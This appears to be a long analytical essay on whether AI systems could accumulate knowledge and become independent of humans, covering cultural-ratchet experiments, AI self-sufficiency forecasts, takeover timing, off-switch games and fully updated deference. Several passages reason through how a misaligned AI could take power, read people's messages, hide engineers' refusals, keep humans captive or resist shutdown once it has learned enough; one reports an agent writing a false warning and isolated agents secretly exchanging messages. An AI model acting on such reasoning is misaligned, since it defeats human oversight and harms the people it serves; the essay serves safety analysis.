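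Once a group had agreed on a letter, it normally kept it indefinitely. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the letter. The agents clearly influenced one another, but they had nothing to improve, since one letter works as well as another. A shared convention might help agents cooperate on something else, as a shared language does, but the experiment did not test that.

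Passing text from one model call to the next doesn't produce accumulation either. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), models repeatedly rephrased a sentence, or translated it into another language and back, for 50 rounds. The chains are "Markovian" because each round uses only the previous output and a prompt. When the model always chose the most probable token, the chain soon settled on one sentence or a short cycle of sentences. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

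Choosing tokens partly at random produced many more distinct sentences, and alternating between two prompts produced more still. Some sentences recurred even when two different models took turns. The added variety was not progress, because nothing in the chain selected better sentences. The data-processing inequality implies that such a chain can lose information about where it started but cannot recover it.

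### Written records and peer checking

Agents have more to build on when earlier agents leave records. In *TerraLingua* (2026), 20 language-model agents start in a simulated world where they must find food to survive. They can reproduce, and each lives for at most 100 time steps, but the artefacts they write, such as notes, maps and rules, remain after they die. On average, the standard populations lasted about 1,670 steps, or more than 16 full lifespans, and each agent produced 5.3 artefacts. *TerraLingua* used a separate language model to trace which artefacts drew on earlier ones, and found branching lines of descent.

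However, these populations did not survive as long as those whose agents could write artefacts but not read any, which lasted about 2,250 steps. *TerraLingua* suggests this was because agents who could not read artefacts had less information to handle. They also shared less and were more aggressive, so reading artefacts did seem to help agents cooperate. But some artefacts were harmful. To keep others out of its way, one agent wrote a false warning that food was scarce in the south.

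Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, added strict selection. Four language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters solved maths problems set at roughly their current level. An answer was kept only if all the other models accepted it. The models then ranked these answers by quality, including clarity, and put the best into a shared memory. After every 1,024 accepted answers, they trained on that memory and moved on to harder problems.

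The average score on four tests rose by between 8.8 points, for the strongest model, and 18.9 points. Removing parts of the system shows what mattered:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Models before the experiment | 41.5 |
| Full system | 54.8 |
| Without the held-out test that limits difficulty | 53.3 |
| Without shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without retraining | 45.5 |
| Without peer checking | 37.8 |

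Without peer checking, the models ended up worse than they had started. The losses from removing the memory and the retraining suggest that the improvement depended on what earlier rounds had passed on. This is the best evidence here of a ratchet among language models, but part of the gain may have come from pooling what the models already knew, since the four came from different developers and had learned from different data. Pooling cannot explain the whole gain if the strongest model improved beyond what the weaker ones could teach it. A stricter comparison would give each model alone as much computing as the whole group used.

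### Models that learn from one another's output

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, studied pooling more directly. They trained one model on science questions, another on school maths, and both on the same collection of books. Each model then trained for 15 rounds on a mixture of its original data and new text from both models. The table gives the prediction error for versions of Llama with 1 billion parameters (lower is better).

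| Test | At the start | After 15 rounds, original data only | After 15 rounds, half model output | After 15 rounds, model output only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Maths model on maths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on maths | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Maths model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When half the training data was model output, each model learned a good deal about the other's subject and lost little knowledge of its own. The science model's perplexity on maths fell from about 7 to about 4. Training only on model output still spread knowledge between the models, but it made the maths model worse at maths.

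The models also became more alike. When half their training data was model output, the similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, where 1 is the maximum. It fell slightly when they trained only on their original data. On maths questions, similarity rose from 0.88 to 0.93.

Both effects follow from Vu and colleagues' theory of linear regression, in which each model's expected estimate is always a weighted combination of the estimates that the original data sets would give. A model can come to estimate a quantity correctly on average even if its own data reveal nothing about it, provided the other models' data cover it. But the combination contains no information that was missing from all the data sets. Exchange can therefore bring every model closer to what the group's data already show. Once the models have shared that information, further exchange adds less,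 and they need information from outside the group to go beyond it.

### Whether a ratchet needs explanations

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that a cultural ratchet requires more than producing and keeping improvements. Learners must also, in their view, recognise how a solution goes beyond earlier ones and explain it, so that others can "lock in" the advance. Chess players did this for AlphaZero when they worked out the principles behind its play. To do the same, Millière and Buckner think, language models would need more stable intentions and better causal models, which current designs might not be able to provide.

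This seems too strict as a general requirement. The agents in the experiments by Cook and colleagues explain nothing, yet later generations build on earlier ones. If a score shows which method works better, a learner can keep that method without knowing why it works. Software can even inherit a skill that nobody understands, because someone can copy the model's weights.

Explanations matter more when an idea has to be applied to a new problem. AlphaZero's chess network does not help with Go, but a well-explained principle might carry over to another problem. Researchers could test this by giving another model some of OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts and checking whether it solved new problems that it could not solve without them. If it did, the ideas would have passed from one AI system to another, even if mathematicians still found the papers unreadable.

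### AI systems that do AI research

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated. This is evidence that agents pass information to each other, but not that it accumulates lastingly.

Lasting accumulation seems more likely in AI research, because one model's findings can help developers build the next. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. By Anthropic's definition, people still supervise the work that Claude leads. The company also acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work, and those models may apply the same standards as Claude.

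Even if the ratings are accurate, the figure shows who did the work, not how much it improved the next model. A large share of routine engineering could matter less than a few good ideas from people. Claude also had new human input throughout, since people were supervising it and doing much of the rest of the work.

Independent evidence is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

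This is consistent with Anthropic's figure, because research involves a lot of engineering, which the agents in the case studies could do. There were also only two cases, and stronger models have since come out. But people had chosen the questions, and it took people to determine that the answers weren't good enough. Later agents that built on those papers without such a check would have inherited the papers' flaws.

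### Many copies of a few models

A million copies of a model are not equivalent to a million different researchers, because they have the same weights and therefore many of the same habits. Some differences develop with experience. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*, ten copies of one model started without assigned personalities or memories and moved around a simulated space while exchanging messages. After 100 steps, they differed in their behaviour, their memories and what they wrote. However, different messages don't necessarily contain different ideas about a hard problem.

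Henrich's formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If agents copy one another perfectly, average skill grows per generation by about 7.5β for a thousand learners and 14.4β for a million, where β is the spread in their results. If the million are similar copies whose results vary only half as much, their skill grows by about 7.2β, slightly less than the thousand's. Similarity therefore slows the growth of skill but doesn't stop it, provided the agents can tell which result is best.

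Similar agents may be bad at catching each other's mistakes. If three checkers each accept 30% of wrong answers, only 2.7% of wrong answers get past all three when their mistakes are independent, but 30% do when they all make the same mistakes. In the experiments by Zhuang, groups of different models improved faster than more uniform groups and levelled off at a higher score.

Using models from several developers helps, but perhaps less than one would expect from the number of companies. Vu and colleagues note that early versions of GPT, Llama and PaLM all trained on Wikipedia and collections of books, and models that train on one another's output become more alike. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that market power could leave the world with only a few dominant models.

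The missing variety can come from people, who have different lives and interests, or from the physical world. If identical copies of a model run different experiments, each can get a result that the others could not have predicted, though all of them may overlook the same experiment.

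## From informational to strategic independence

An AI system that no longer needs information from people may still be unable to act without their help. Strategic independence is the ability to pursue goals against human opposition or without human help. AlphaZero learned superhuman chess without any human examples, but anyone with access to its chips could have stopped it by switching them off. A system can also have strategic independence without informational independence. If an AI system controlled a country's weapons and banks, it could overrule people while still relying on doctors to report new diseases and on engineers to explain why a turbine had failed.

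### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), by METR forecaster Ajeya Cotra, gives the most exact definition of complete independence. It describes a set of AI systems and supporting infrastructure such that, if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". Such systems would not depend on people for information or material support.

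As Cotra describes it, the systems would first have to keep themselves running by using robots to maintain power plants and buildings. They could make some extra copies by shrinking themselves or making their code more efficient. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new sources of power. Eventually they would also have to cope with shortages, pollution and geomagnetic storms, which would take science that humans don't yet have.

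Under this definition, self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. AI systems might be able to run this whole industrial chain while people still built and maintained the power plants. If everyone then died, the systems might not build enough robots in time to save the grid, so they would not count as self-sufficient. Cotra considers this a strength of the definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate as soon as they can, because automation will make production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay this by more than a couple of years. If she is wrong, the gap between ability and self-sufficiency could last much longer, and people would decide when to close it.

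Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she describes a possible route. In the early 2030s, AI systems become better than the best human experts at everything a person can do remotely from a computer. They then use human labour to build robots, and perhaps a year or two later the robots do all the work of making more chips and robots.

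According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), Cotra wrote in March that she had underestimated AI capabilities, because AI systems were already starting to reach the levels she had predicted in January. Self-sufficient AI might therefore also arrive sooner than she forecast, though better software alone does not put robots in mines and power plants.

### Why Lee expects a longer wait

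Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He and Cotra compared their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), an interview in the magazine Asterisk.

Lee's view comes partly from reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where boxes on wheels delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere. He thinks this is probably because they were expensive to maintain and earned little, not because they needed a technical breakthrough. He expects the same trouble with humanoid robots, which also have much worse hands than people. A robot that needs a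 new elbow motor every week is a poor substitute for a human body, which heals itself and works for decades. He thinks it will take 10 to 20 years after a good prototype to produce the 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots required.

Cotra suspects that software limits today's robots more than their bodies do. If so, better software could make many existing robots useful at once. She also thinks superintelligent systems might skip such robots and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

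Fortune's *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI* (2026) cites a Goldman projection that the market for humanoid robots will grow from 20,000 in 2025 to 1.4 million in 2035, doubling about every 20 months. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. At the projected rate, the market would reach 20 million robots in about 2041, after Cotra's ten years but well before Lee's fifty. This comparison is crude because specialised machines could do much of the work and cleverer AI could speed up manufacturing. On the other hand, 20 million robots would not replace 20 million people if they broke down every week.

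### What chip workers know but have not written down

Even robots with perfect hands would need to know what to do. In Popper's thought experiment, people keep their libraries but lose their machines. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might still need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

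AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* makes a similar point about "transformative" AI (TAI). It describes much of the knowledge behind advanced chips as "local and illegible", kept in engineers' minds and passed on through apprenticeship, and notes that other organisations have struggled to copy it.

Economists call this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people struggle to put into words. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do?* cites an influential 2003 paper in which Autor and colleagues argued that machines could not do non-routine tasks that rely on such knowledge. Driving in traffic seems to be one of these tasks, yet Lee himself says that Waymo's self-driving cars now basically work. Machines can evidently acquire some skills that nobody has written down, but not from the archive alone.

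Cotra's first reply to Lee is that companies will already have trained AI systems on these tasks, because automating them is profitable. Lee questions how profitable it would be, since replacing the staff might not make a factory run much faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, for which there are too few trained people. This seems right for chip factories, but less convincing for an obscure supplier of valves or chemicals, where few companies would bother to train a system on the work. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover such cases.

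Her second reply is that AI systems may learn well enough to do without this training. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. As in automated laboratories, extra machines would not shorten a series of trials in which each depends on the last. If the effect of a change shows only in finished chips three months later, twenty corrections would take five years. Measurements at earlier stages could reveal many faults sooner, so the process might take much less time.

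The two replies complement each other, since a system trained on most of the work would have fewer gaps to fill by experiment. Both assume that machines need to acquire the workers' knowledge only once. This may be too optimistic because equipment changes, but a system that ran the factory would also be the first to detect the changes.

### AI systems that direct human workers

Complete self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker ones will matter more for policy. One would be reached when about a thousand people doing unskilled physical work could sustain a population of AI systems. The workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI would tell them what to do. People would still supply labour, but the AI systems would no longer need their expertise.

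Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, although he hopes people would refuse to take part. But while Cotra imagines millions of robots doing nearly everything and only thousands of people filling the gaps, Lee's first guess is tens of millions of people, because the remaining work is scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile produces something essential, somebody has to be there to do the 1% of the work that a robot can't.

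The number of people AI production needs affects how easily a hostile system could find its workers. Cotra points out that a system that needed a few hundred or a few thousand people could coerce them or rely on volunteers. She wants someone to map the whole production chain and track how many people it needs. Their exchange contains only guesses at that number.

### The argument from timing

Suppose a misaligned AI's plan first needs some piece of information at time n, and the system can get it without people's cooperation from time s onwards. It might do so by observing people, running an experiment, stealing a file or training on the information in advance. Dependence on people blocks the plan only if

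n < s

Even then, a system that can wait loses only s − n. If AI systems always needed new human discoveries, but only every few decades, that need would not stop a month-long takeover.

Over a few weeks, the system would run short only of current facts, such as which passwords people had changed, who had noticed the attempt and what they planned to do about it. Secrecy is a real defence, because a surprise could ruin the plan. But people have to communicate to organise a response, and a system that can read their messages doesn't need their cooperation. New training text would make no difference, because the attempt would be over before a developer could train a successor on it. The system could estimate people's judgements from records of past crises and from their first reactions, and a plan based on existing technology would not need new discoveries.

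Over several years, an AI system would mainly lack judgement and current facts about particular machines. The unwritten knowledge of chip workers becomes important at this stage. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, lasts about five to seven years. If a system has chips of all ages, each lasts exactly six years, and nobody makes new ones, half will be left after three years. With the 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency that Villalobos and colleagues cite, that half could do nearly eight times as much as all the chips did at the start, though progress might be slower without human researchers. No chips would be left after six years, so the system would have to restart production well before then.

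The old archive would still provide enough training text over this period, and quick experiments could replace many human discoveries. But a system that killed or drove away the chip workers could fail because it lacked their judgement, if Lee is right about how long it takes to relearn their skills. If Cotra is right that companies will already have trained AI systems on this work, s comes before n and there is no shortage.

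Over decades, the system would be most likely to run short of discoveries. It would meet new shortages and failures that the old record doesn't explain, and some answers might come only from long-running studies. New human writing would matter mostly for the discoveries and current facts it contained. The system would still need current facts about people for as long as they could oppose it, and it would need their judgement if its goals involved pleasing them. But a system with decades also has the most time to build its own laboratories and instruments. Human discoveries would remain essential only if something kept automated research from replacing them throughout that time.

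AI Impacts adds that a system with long-term goals would risk its future if it killed everyone before testing whether it could run the supply chain alone. It also argues that people would notice such tests more easily than hidden bad intentions. A commenter objects that the post never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so misses partial solutions. One possible solution is not to hide the tests. If chipmakers automate their factories for profit, they will run the tests themselves and announce the results as good news.

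### Holding power while relying on people

A system could also take power before it was self-sufficient and keep people working. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND writes that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and carry on without human support. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI would usually take control before killing people, that taking control would require much less of the AI, and that once in control it would have no need to hurry. Only the last of Vermeer's conditions requires self-sufficiency, and a system that only ruled people could do without it.

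The Observatory's example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants, not counting deaths in the rest of the invasion. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares misaligned AI to the European powers that divided up Africa and extracted its labour and resources. Colonial mines and plantations could not run without African workers, but this did not give the workers control of them.

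An AI system's reliance on people gives them leverage only if they can coordinate to withhold what the system needs. Suppose 1,000 engineers understand a process and 50 are enough to keep it going. To stop it, at least 951 have to refuse. If 90% refuse, the other 100 can still run it.

Each engineer's decision may also depend on what the others do. *Power Lies Trembling*, Richard Ngo's review of books about coups and social change, discusses threshold models, in which people act once enough others have. If one of 100 engineers will refuse regardless, a second will refuse once one other has, a third once two have, and so on, all 100 end up refusing. If the second engineer instead waits for two refusals, only the first ever refuses, although the engineers' attitudes have hardly changed. An AI system that controlled their messages could try to hide the first few refusals from the rest.

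Organisations may be better at withholding information before a takeover. In a discussion at Understanding AI, someone who appears to be Lee argues that if a stranger started asking many of a company's employees oddly specific questions, the company would notice and tell them to stop answering. Another participant points out that large organisations still fall for phishing emails. A company can warn all its staff at once, which people under an AI's control might be unable to do.

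Even a coordinated refusal can fail if the other side can replace the labour it loses and cut off food that the workers need. In September 1944, Dutch railway workers went on strike at the request of their government in exile. The Germans brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed and blocked food shipments to the western Netherlands for weeks.

Knowledge is usually harder to withhold than labour. A technician who repairs a pump has to come back for the next repair, but one who explains how to fix it may never be needed again, because software can copy the explanation to every machine. People who supply information keep their leverage longest when the information keeps changing and an AI system can't observe it itself.

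## Whether needing humans for information would restrain a misaligned AI

If a misaligned AI needed information that only living people could supply, killing them would damage its own plans. This seems to offer people some protection even if nobody manages to give AI systems the right goals. To show that such an AI would leave humanity alone, the argument needs five premises:

1. The AI's goals require some information that it doesn't have.
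2. Only living humans produce that information.
3. No archive, simulation, AI substitute or small captive group would serve nearly as well.
4. The information is worth more to the AI than the cost and risk of leaving humans alone.
5. The AI knows all this.

Elon Musk made the best-known version of this argument when he launched xAI in 2023. He said that an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because a universe with humanity is more interesting than a universe without it. On this view, the AI would need information because it is curious, and only people could satisfy its curiosity about people.

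### Whether humans would be the best source

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reply to this idea in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They doubt that a superintelligence would be curious the way humans are. Chess programs win without the dedication that human champions need, and a superintelligence could likewise test hypotheses without finding anything fascinating. If it did value interesting things, it could probably find more interesting uses for the matter and energy that keep people alive, such as building other kinds of mind to study.

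Another page of the supplement, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, argues against expecting an AI to want human advice. A person working with a chess program plays better than a person alone but worse than the program alone, and doctors who combine their knowledge with an AI's often do worse than the AI. If varied perspectives were useful, a superintelligence could design minds that were more varied than humans and cheaper to run. Current systems are bad at producing such variety, since copies of a model share its tendencies and models that train on one another's output become more alike. But a system able to decide humanity's fate would presumably be much more capable.

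Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI could do a million things other than build a flourishing human civilisation. The number of alternatives doesn't show how likely any of them are. Training on human text and human ratings might make an interest in people much more common among actual AI systems than among all possible minds. Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing when they observe that people often start from an outcome they like and then look for reasons why an AI would want it too.

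The argument is also weakened because most of the information that only living people can supply is about people. If people are only an obstacle to an AI's goals, it no longer needs that information once it has removed them. The argument therefore works best for an AI whose goals involve people in some distorted way, such as one that wants to collect as many human conversations as possible.

### What the information would have to be worth

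Information is valuable to a decision-maker only if it could change a decision. Its value is the expected result of choosing with the information minus the expected result of choosing without it:

value of information = E[max U] − max E[U]

Here U is how well an option turns out, "max" picks the best option, and E is the average over everything the AI considers possible. Suppose an AI has to choose between two designs for an enormous project, one worth 100 and the other 90, with no idea which is which. A blind choice is worth 95 on average, so knowing the answer is worth 5. If the AI can choose correctly 80% of the time by studying its archive, it can expect 98 without help, and living people can add only 2.

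Leaving people alone is worthwhile for the AI only if

what they add beyond the best substitute > resources they use + (chance that they stop the AI × what it would lose)

Suppose free people would always lead the AI to the right design, but would use resources worth 0.3 and have a 3% chance of stopping the project. A captive group would lead it to the right design 95% of the time, use resources worth 0.1, and have a 0.2% chance of stopping the project.

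| What the AI does | Expected value of its choice | Resources used | Expected loss from interference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone and uses the archive | 98.0 | 0 | 0 | 98.0 |
| Keeps a captive group | 99.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.2 |
| Leaves everyone free | 100.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 96.7 |

In this example, the AI keeps captives. If free people's chance of stopping the project fell to 0.1%, leaving them free would be worth 99.6 to the AI and become its best option. The AI's need for information would therefore protect people's freedom only once they were nearly harmless to it.

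These numbers are invented, and they leave out the resources and risk involved in attacking people. An AI that expected to lose a fight would have a good reason to leave people alone, but because of their strength rather than the information they provide.

The case for restraint is stronger if the AI takes into account that extinction is irreversible. Suppose it sees a 1% chance that it will one day need something only humans can supply, worth 40 on the same scale. Keeping humans then has an expected value of 0.4, which is more than the value of the resources they use (0.3), as long as they pose almost no danger. But an overconfident AI might overlook this, kill everyone and discover its mistake afterwards. A cautious one could preserve what it might need by keeping far fewer people alive, or perhaps just a sufficiently detailed record of them.

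### Survival without freedom

Cattle are numerous because farmers need them, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. But cattle aren't free, and an AI that needed people might similarly keep them alive without leaving them free.

A misaligned AI that needed humans for information might not need them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI interested in its own history could preserve human brains "in amber" or record how people's atoms were arranged. In the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living, an AI keeps such records, its probes meet aliens in deep space, and the aliens buy a copy and run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider this a happy ending, and they think the outcome would probably be horrible if an AI found humans the most fascinating thing possible.

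If the AI did need living people for information, it probably wouldn't need all eight billion. Cotra and Lee discuss how many people AI systems would need for labour, and the same question arises for information. A few people could answer questions about taste. If the AI wanted a human culture that kept developing difficult skills, a small town might be enough, since Henrich's disputed model suggests a minimum of about 1,670 learners for a skill that is hard to copy.

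Some information depends on freedom. Prices are a poor guide to what people want if nobody can refuse to buy, and frightened people tend to say what their captors want to hear. An AI that wanted to know how people behave without interference would have to leave them alone, at least in that respect. This is probably the best argument that a need for information would protect freedom as well as survival. But people who don't realise that something is managing their society may behave much as free people do, so the AI could hide its control instead of giving it up. It could also allow them every freedom except those that threatened it, such as the freedom to build a rival AI.

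### Uncertainty about what people want

A different mechanism might restrain an AI that is trying to do what people want but is unsure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering an action whose value to a human is U, which can be negative. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

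A perfectly rational human lets the robot continue only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], while the better of acting at once and switching off is worth max(E[U], 0). The difference is the value of the information in the human's decision. It can't be negative, so the robot never gains by disabling its switch as long as the human is rational.

Suppose U has a 60% chance of being +10 and a 40% chance of being −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human prevents the bad outcome. The robot's incentive to keep the switch working is the difference, 4.

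This incentive shrinks as the robot learns. If p is the probability that the plan is good, and p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p. Waiting is therefore worth 10(1 − p) more than acting, a difference that disappears when the robot is certain the plan is good.

Human mistakes can make the gap negative. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. If a person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, the gap becomes 10(1 − p − e). In that case, the robot defers only while it is more likely to be wrong than the person is.

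| Robot's confidence that its plan is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more realistically, that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any kind of human irrationality, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

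A designer could keep the robot deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful. The loss of usefulness grew when the robot had more actions to choose from, so deference may be hardest to arrange for systems that make the most complicated decisions.

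### After the AI has learned what it can

In the off-switch game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide what to do. Yudkowsky argues that a capable AI would do this, an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference.

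Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that considers three utility functions, or possible measures of what is good, equally likely to be correct. The AI begins to pursue one of them, sees its programmers approach the off switch, and concludes that this function must be wrong, which leaves two. To add illustrative numbers, suppose the AI could achieve a value of 100 if it knew the right function, but only 50 on average by guessing or compromising. People would achieve 60 without it. Shutting down is therefore better than acting immediately. But the AI could also resist shutdown, find out which function is right, and then achieve 100. This is its best option unless finding out reduces this value by more than 40. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist as soon as it can.

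The AI defers to people only because it believes that their behaviour reflects the right function. If their behaviour does reflect it, the AI can learn the function by watching them. Blocking this option by making the AI believe that it can't learn by observation would therefore also remove its reason to defer.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a simpler example. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but doesn't know what that colour is. When people try to switch it off, they point out that it still needs them to get the colour right. The AI asks them for the colour, and they say red. It then no longer needs them, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

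Most human wishes are harder to learn than a favourite colour, and they change, so an AI whose goal was to satisfy them would have to keep learning. But it could learn by watching people without letting them stop it. It could also influence people so that their wishes became easier to predict.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an AI watching ordinary behaviour can remain unsure of a person's goal even if the person never makes a mistake, because one action may be best for several goals. Suppose the AI considers two goals equally likely. Only one action is best under the true goal, while that action and one alternative tie for best under the other. If people choose evenly between equally good actions, seeing the shared action raises the AI's confidence in the true goal only from 50% to 67%. Lasting uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the AI will keep deferring to people,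 however. According to an argument on Arbital, an AI that expects to learn nothing more will act on the average of the remaining possibilities.

### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, leads a research centre at Berkeley that works on "assistance games", in which an AI tries to help a person whose goals it has to learn. In his replies to Astral Codex Ten, he says that MIRI's argument assumes an AI that is certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out from the start everything that people want. An AI that started with a broad range of possibilities for what people want would move towards the truth as it learned, and would meanwhile act cautiously and ask permission. Russell has no objection to an AI that insists on continuing to observe if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If observing might do harm, the AI would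 again have a reason to ask.

He adds that small errors need not be disastrous, because if an AI pursued a goal 0.1% different from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve alone. This is right if the 0.1% refers to lost value, but it doesn't follow if it refers to how much the designers left out, since a goal that covered everything people care about except breathable air could be fatal.

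Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which may happen long before it is certain. He expects that under any learning rule people can currently write down, the AI would still be far from human values at that point. Even with a perfect rule, he argues, the AI wouldn't let people stop it, though they wouldn't need to. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men mainly disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what humans want that nobody could correct.

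People lose little when an AI stops needing their guidance if it has learned what they want, but an AI that has learned incorrectly can also lose its reason to defer. An AI's uncertainty about human wishes therefore protects people most while it is still learning and can't easily resist.

### When the design itself is wrong

Some errors prevent deference from the start. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a 10% chance that programmers have put a plus sign where they needed a minus in the AI's reward function. An AI with this error always prefers a plan that has a 50% chance of being disastrous for people. People therefore face a 5% chance of losing 50, an average loss of 2.5, while they can gain at most 2 when things go well.

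Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects the plan to succeed whatever people want, so their order to stop gives it no information that would change its decision. If programmers instead force the AI to obey a shutdown order, people can ask for a safer plan worth 1 and shut the AI down if it ignores them, which gives them an average result of 0.9.

But the faulty AI may find a way to avoid the situation in which the switch works. Carey considers rewarding it for shutting down, but then even a sound AI would switch itself off. Another remedy is to compensate the AI for whatever it would lose by shutting down. In Carey's examples, this worked when avoiding the switch left the AI slightly worse off, but failed when it left the AI slightly better off. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works despite errors in the rest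 of the system. Such a module would restrain even an AI that needed nothing from people.

### Keeping an AI short of information

People could also try to restrain an AI by withholding information it would need to cause harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses this in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a form of "stunting", or limiting a system's abilities or its access to information. An AI that had never learned about human psychology or computer networks should find it harder to manipulate people or escape.

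Bostrom doubts that limiting an AI's access to information would reliably restrain it. A superintelligence might infer a great deal from its own source code and hardware, which reflect their designers' choices. Designers would also have to limit the system enough to keep it from being dangerous without making it useless.

The first of these doubts applies to some kinds of information more than others. An AI may be able to learn how programmers think from source code, but not a password that somebody chose at random and kept elsewhere. Language models already learn most general knowledge about people in pretraining, so it is too late to withhold that from them. Developers also connect their systems to search engines because users want current answers. Even isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Withholding information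 is more promising for particular secrets, such as how a monitoring system works or when an inspection will happen.

### Losing the restraint gradually

People's usefulness may already restrain institutions, and that restraint could weaken without any AI attacking anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's labour and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

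In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to labour. Companies pay people because they need workers, and then make what those people want to buy. If AI systems do the work, most people no longer have wages to spend, and companies have less reason to serve them. Similarly, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less need for educated and cooperative citizens, and so less reason to give them a say.

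Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so beliefs that destroyed the communities holding them tended to disappear too. Ideas that AI systems could store and spread among themselves would not face that limit. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their accounts entered later models' training data, and models from other companies could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

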